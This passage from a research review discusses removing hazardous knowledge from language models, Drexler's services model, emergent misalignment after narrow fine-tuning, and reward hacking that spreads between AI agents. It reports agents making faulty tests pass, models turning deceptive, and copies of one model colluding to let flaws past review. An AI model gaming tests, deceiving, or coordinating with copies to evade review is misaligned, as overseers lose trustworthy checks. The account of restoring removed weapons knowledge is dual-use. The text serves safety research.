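The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never had its biology knowledge removed. For comparison, they included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted text.

| Method of removal | Biology text needed to restore performance |
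|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology after selective gradient masking took about two-thirds as much text, which suggests that little of the knowledge was left to recover. But part of the resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly worse at everything. A weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same level of general performance, recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

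These models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so the results cover only how well they predicted text. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. For example, if a model's biology knowledge had been removed, a user could paste in passages from a biology textbook.

### Several removable subjects at once

Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects and larger models. Every layer has a main perceptron and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stands in for specialised software. Text on each subject trains that subject's modules and sometimes the rest of the network. Developers can switch each subject's modules on or off independently, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

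The researchers measure what a version has lost with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. In a model with 800 million parameters and fully labelled text, removing a module lowered this ratio about as much as filtering did. When only half of the text was labelled, the average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 after removing modules and 0.85 after filtering.

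A model can predict much of a virology paper without knowing any virology, because much of the text is ordinary scientific English. The ratio therefore stays well above zero even for a model that has never seen the subject, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't by itself show that the removal failed. For the same reason, the ratio is a poor guide to whether anyone could still get dangerous help from the model.

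Roland and colleagues found that removal became more complete as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. Their retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject. They expect that someone with much more text or compute could partly restore a removed subject, even in a model trained on filtered data.

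A simpler method did equally well when the labels were complete. The researchers trained a model without the four subjects, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each subject, so the removable parts were separate from the start. The add-ons worked less well when combined, and the method did no better than filtering when half of the labels were missing.

### Moving hazardous knowledge out of an existing model

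All these methods have to begin before the model has learned the hazardous subject. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, published a method called REX for mixtures of experts that have already learned it:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router chooses much more often for hazardous text than for general text. Add a copy of each to the model, and weaken the originals.
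2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts. General text changes only the original experts, and can't use the new ones. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and other tokens elsewhere.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to remove some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

The researchers tested REX on three open models. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning in the last three rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

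| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Full model fine-tuned, new experts deleted afterwards | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |

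Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing on WMDP-Bio, and RMU removed most of the rest. Jin and colleagues attribute what remained after the deletion to knowledge still stored in the original experts and in the attention layers and other shared parts, which REX leaves unchanged during the move.

The new experts still affect the model's score. Putting them back into the cleaned model raised it from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, another of the three models, deleting the new experts before any cleanup lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead lowered it only to 78.9%.

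How well the removal lasts depends on who does the fine-tuning. The paper's emphasised figure of 42.8% applies to a developer who fine-tunes the full model, lets the new experts absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, and deletes them just before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. In the closest test of that case, the researchers fine-tuned the model after the deletion, and its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. That was still well below the 78.8% for RMU alone, but the fine-tuning had restored about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. The researchers had also removed life-science material from the fine-tuning data, whereas an attacker would include it.

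REX was more robust for cybersecurity. Qwen3.5's score on the corresponding test fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, and rose to only 35.9% when the researchers fine-tuned the reduced model.

### Can anyone separate dual-use knowledge?

Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also has legitimate uses. The side effects of REX suggest that it is hard to remove only the harmful part. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU scores after hazardous biology knowledge was removed.

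On Intern-S2, RMU alone cut WMDP-Bio to 33.3% and left the score on ordinary biology and health at 85.8%, but fine-tuning then brought WMDP-Bio back to 81.0%. Deleting the experts as well made the removal more durable, with WMDP-Bio recovering only to 64.6%, but it also cut the score on ordinary biology and health to 68.2%. One possible reason for this tradeoff is that hazardous and ordinary biology draw on the same knowledge, so a model that keeps its ordinary biology also keeps most of what it needs to recover the hazardous part.

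Other researchers expect this kind of entanglement. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the two kinds of knowledge share reasoning pathways and lie close together in a model's activity. Cloud and colleagues concede that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could improve the trade-off. Roland and colleagues say that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

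A model can also infer facts that have been removed from it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of neurons, so that they could switch off a single article. This removed most facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. But the model could still work out some of the article's unique facts, and so could a model retrained without the article. Similarly, if a developer removes every description of a dangerous procedure, the model could still work out the missing steps if they follow from general biology.

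Removing a part also does little about dangers that come from combining ordinary capabilities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the distinctive risk of automated science to systems that combine knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution. Its recommendations include restrictions on autonomous purchasing and checks by suppliers of materials, which work even if no part of the model is removed.

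Developers can avoid part of the problem by separating out a whole subject rather than only its dangerous parts. Roland and colleagues propose putting all of virology in a removable module and giving it only to users with a legitimate need. The public version would then be less useful to students and doctors. *Mark, Don't Erase* instead proposes keeping the knowledge and training the model to recognise and refuse hazardous questions. That preserves ordinary uses but loses the main advantage of removal, because the knowledge stays in the weights.

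Topics are also easier to separate than tendencies such as deception, because developers can sort documents by topic. The only evidence here about behaviour comes from a toy experiment in which Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to two kinds of square on a small grid, using gradient routing to assign each kind to its own expert. They could steer the agent away from the unwanted kind by switching off one expert, even when they had labels for only a small share of the training runs. They warn that what remains after removing a behaviour will not always be coherent.

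The weak modularity of ordinary models therefore results from how developers train them, and other training can produce parts that are worth removing. For now, removing parts is a credible way to restrict a topic that the developer names in advance and that most users can do without, especially if the developer keeps the weights private so that nobody else can retrain the model. It is much less secure for a model that anyone can download, and it offers little protection against dangers that nobody thought to label or that arise from combining ordinary skills.

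## One model in many roles: separate services or one mind

A developer who can't remove something dangerous from a model can still limit the model's tasks. Drexler's description of AI as a range of services supports this hope. Unlike the other hopes, this one can rely on boundaries outside the network.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

In Drexler's model, general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. A request for a new aircraft might go to a service that works out what the customer wants, and then to others that propose designs, criticise them and test them. No component needs every ability, and Drexler expected the architecture to be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

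Drexler separated a service's function from its implementation, as software engineers do. They start with the behaviour they want and then ask what could provide it, so a service doesn't have to be a separate network. They can limit a component they don't understand by controlling its computing resources, its communication channels and whether it can change after release. Drexler also held that structure comes from composing components, not from dividing a unitary system. His proposal doesn't need modules inside a trained network, so weak clusterability is no objection to it.

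A service can have a bounded task and still draw on broad knowledge. His example is translation, which improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, although each job still ends once the service has translated the text it was given.

Drexler also rejected the idea that a system of capable services must behave like a single agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called its utility. But a group of such agents need not have a utility of its own. Suppose three services choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote:

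| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the group has no utility function to maximise, even though each member has one.

The example works only because the services have different preferences. If all three had service 1's preferences, the group would choose exactly as service 1 would alone. Drexler's argument shows that a system of services need not be one agent, but it gives little assurance about services that are copies of one model.

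### What foundation models changed

A few companies train very large general models, called foundation models, and adapt them to particular jobs with instructions or some extra training, because this costs less than training a separate model for each job. If training a model costs 100 units and adapting one costs 1, fifty separately trained services cost 5,000 units, while fifty adaptations of one model cost 150, including the original training. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, and readers could easily take it to predict that developers would instead train a new model for each task.

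The main safety objection to the services picture is that services meant to check each other may fail together. If most services descend from the same few models, a fault in one of those models can reappear in all its descendants.

Suppose a programming service makes a serious error in 1% of its tasks, and a reviewing service misses 10% of serious errors. If reviewers fail independently, errors remain in 0.1% of tasks after one review and 0.001% after three. But suppose 30% of the errors fall in a blind spot that every copy of the model shares, and reviewers independently miss 10% of the rest. Errors then remain in 0.37% of tasks after one review and 0.30% after three, and adding more copies cannot reduce the rate below 0.30%.

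Drexler has since revisited his report in light of language models. He acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, whereas one general technology can provide many distinct services. He saw this as partly good news, because a general model is easy to adapt to a focused role. But he also accepted that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He added that these models can imitate many kinds of character, so they could readily act out dangerous ones, regardless of what a rational agent would do in their place.

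### Can developers divide hard tasks into services?

The services model had critics before foundation models became common. Ngo's main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) was that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He argued that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing.

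Ngo did not deny that advanced AI might have modules, but he objected to requiring people to specify or even understand each module's role, because systems that learn their own internal divisions would outperform systems that have to use human-designed ones. He added that a service must perform a specific known task. Otherwise each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and their combination could still be dangerous in all the usual ways. This is a good reason not to treat modules found inside a network as services.

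He also worried that the service coordinating the others might be the unbounded agent the design was meant to avoid, because it would need broad knowledge, long-term plans and authority over many components. Some critics go further and argue that any division either loses the abilities that make advanced AI useful or leaves one service with enough of them to pose the whole safety problem by itself.

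Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt even between highly capable systems, for example by having systems with different knowledge compete to find flaws in each other's proposals and keep no memory of earlier encounters. This argument is reasonable for systems that differ, but much weaker for a proposer and a critic that run on the same weights.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson thought the critics were too confident that large systems would be unified. He compared the question to a firm's choice between making a component and buying it. Firms make what they have to coordinate closely with their central decisions and buy what they can specify in a contract. Most have not grown into the giant monopolies that Marx expected. Hanson noted that even the machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure, and he expected systems of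 much wider scope to need more. He also observed that both sides agree that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than the insides of the services.

Companies build general models, as the critics expected, but also deploy them in many bounded jobs, as Drexler expected. There is still disagreement about how much safety the boundaries between those jobs provide.

### Boundaries around a role

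Engineers can separate two roles played by the same model in at least four ways:

- Task: each job has a defined product and ends when the model delivers it.
- Memory: each job starts without any record of the others.
- Permissions: the surrounding software decides which files, tools and accounts the model can use.
- Interfaces: roles exchange only certain kinds of information, such as a finished program without the reasoning behind it.

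A model that translates manuals may know a lot about virology, but it can't order laboratory supplies if the software gives it no way to place orders. This is true even if translation and virology use exactly the same neurons, so a model can serve in bounded roles without having internal modules.

The boundaries have gaps. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, as Spera's theorem shows. Permissions also limit only what a role can do directly, not how honestly or carefully it does its job, so a translator with no tools can still mistranslate a safety warning.

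Internal modules would not close that second gap. A network could have one module for programming, another for reviewing programs, and a third, used in both tasks, that determines how strongly the model favours answers that please its grader. Removing either of the first two modules would harm only its own task, a perfect double dissociation, yet the third would still influence the model's answers in both roles. The specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found for language and various kinds of reasoning are compatible with this arrangement, because their tasks tested abilities, not dispositions. Researchers have directly tested whether dispositions stay within one kind of work.

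### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to recommend crimes and praise dictators in answer to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code alone was not enough, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered.

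Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while matching sets of good advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Broad misalignment also appeared when the researchers rewarded wrong answers through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer.

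Larger open models are also vulnerable. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that learn to cheat during training also misbehave elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved on unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after similar cheating on real coding tasks, but they did find more deception and sabotage of oversight, the tendencies that matter most to a developer who wants one role to check another.

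### Why the misbehaviour spreads

One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the kind of speaker it should imitate, and a speaker who secretly writes insecure code probably behaves badly elsewhere too. A rival explanation is that the bad behaviour spreads by accident, because the training adjustments that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

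Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many directions, or features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective one, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples also reversed the misalignment.

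*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents most closely related to these features were often about villains and domination. Models may therefore learn these characters from ordinary text, before anyone fine-tunes them on bad advice.

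Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers to read, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its activity differed. In each of four unrelated domains, the differences defined a four-dimensional subspace. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, pairs of these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size.

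He then removed this subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to the original model's activity produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. These results favour the view that fine-tuning draws on something the model already has. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also supports this view. It found that a model's activity on particular questions before fine-tuning predicted how well the model would behave on those questions afterwards.

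Modularity may not keep a model's roles apart. The persona subspace is a fairly good module by the ablation test, because it is small and removing it has a specific effect. But many domains share it, so it connects roles instead of separating them, much as every part of Parnas's program depended on the line-storage module. A more modular network could have an even cleaner persona module while its roles were less independent.

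Nadaf's results come from one model and have two important limits. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so he could not block the misalignment while keeping that behaviour. He also could not reproduce the result of Betley's control, in which presenting the insecure code as educational should prevent the misalignment. With that framing, 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% without it. At this scale, the evidence that implied intent drives the effect comes from measurements of gradients, not from the model's answers.

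### How widely dispositions are shared

The spread is far from uniform. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding test questions from the same domain as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

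change = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

The change is the increase in a behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceived in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the change would be 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, hardly changed.

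A model's dispositions don't all move together. In Gemma-4-31B, the average change was only 0.079, but deception changed by 0.425. Dangerous content rose by 0.032, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons did not rise. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B does not prove that a model can keep its dispositions within one domain, because the training may have had less effect on this model. The researchers trained small sets of added weights instead of the full network, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers these additions did not reach the part that moves information between tokens. Ministral became less capable, which may account for part of its high score. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

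A short test can miss a change of this kind. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions but changed discrimination by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some attempted remedies only hide the misalignment, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it. A developer who tests a role only on its usual inputs might never encounter the trigger.

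All of these experiments test the effects of further training. If a developer fine-tunes a separate copy of a model for each service, bad training data for one service can't alter the other copies. Separate copies don't protect against dispositions that the original model already had, and a developer who updates a single model for every role doesn't get this protection.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

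Instances of a model can also influence each other while their weights stay fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents, each a single working session of a model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. They were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report an impossible task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

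In many conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, where those that passed the tests were labelled "accepted". The rows in the table come from several experiments and show results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used for about four-fifths of the agents.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
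| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer judged a teammate's cheat and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an empty record | 32% |

Vaid traced the high rate in the first round to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Teammates did not cause the high first-round rate, since there was nothing yet to copy.

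Teammates' work had its own strong effect on cheating. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected. They seem to have learned from the record both that cheating was allowed and which method worked.

In tests on networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent per network always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task.

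These results are evidence against the independence of separate instances, but they also support one boundary that the services model relies on. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated on the new problem if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen an empty record. Clearing the memory between tasks removed most of the influence.

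The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, and the tasks behind this result were all programming problems with a single faulty test.

Influence of this kind doesn't show that the instances form one mind, because people with separate minds copy each other too. The technology site tbreak reports that in a DeepMind experiment with a swarm of 100, agents that shared a library of results reacted to a spreading cheat in different ways. Some exploited it, while about 24% audited false proofs, warned others or filed complaints. There is also some evidence of spread outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes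 unwanted behaviour spreading through a swarm via a message board, but says the strength of the effect is unclear because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### What "one mind" could mean

People who ask whether a model in many roles is really one mind may mean any of four things, and measurements of modularity bear on each very differently.

| Meaning | What decides it | What modularity measurements can show |
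|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | which model the developer deploys | whether different roles use different parts of the weights |
| Shared goals or dispositions | mainly training, and partly instructions | whether one part of the network drives a tendency in several roles |
| Shared memory | the software around the model | nothing |
| Coordinated action | goals, communication and common circumstances | nothing directly |

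Roles played by one model share weights by definition, but this alone does little to show whether they act as separate services or one mind. Two instances with the same weights can receive opposite instructions and argue against each other, and neither has access to what the other has done unless someone provides that information.

Shared dispositions matter more. Experiments like Nadaf's can reveal them because researchers look for a direction inside the network that represents a tendency, then test its effect across domains. Clusterability scores and overlaps between tasks can't show whether a disposition is shared.

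Memory is stored outside the network. Two instances have the same n-cut whether or not they share a notebook, because they have the same weights.

Coordinated action is the most worrying possibility, and cutting off communication doesn't fully prevent it. Suppose a programmer and a reviewer are copies of one model that tends to protect work like its own. The programmer leaves a flaw, and the reviewer recognises the style and lets it pass. Without exchanging messages, each has correctly predicted what a copy of itself would do. None of the experiments above tested for this kind of coordination. In Vaid's, agents followed examples they could read.

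### What separate roles can and cannot provide

Developers can safely treat one model as separate services when confining it. Limits on tools, memory and data reduce the harm any one instance can do, even if the model has bad dispositions, as long as developers check which permissions are dangerous in combination.

Treating the roles as independent checks on one another is much harder to justify. Fine-tuning in one domain can change honesty in others, copies can share blind spots, and an instance that reads another's work may reproduce its faults. A reviewer from a different model family is a better check, because models differ so much in how they respond to bad training data and bad examples. But two families may still share a weakness, since companies train their models on overlapping text, and Domingues and colleagues found at least a slight rise in deception in all eight models. Before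 relying on one role to check another, a developer would need to test how often both fail on the same case, and to repeat the test after every round of training.

Confinement is easiest for short jobs with a clear product. A role that manages a company's other AI services for months needs a long memory, wide permissions and contact with every other role. That leaves little separation, so safety depends mainly on the dispositions of the model in charge.
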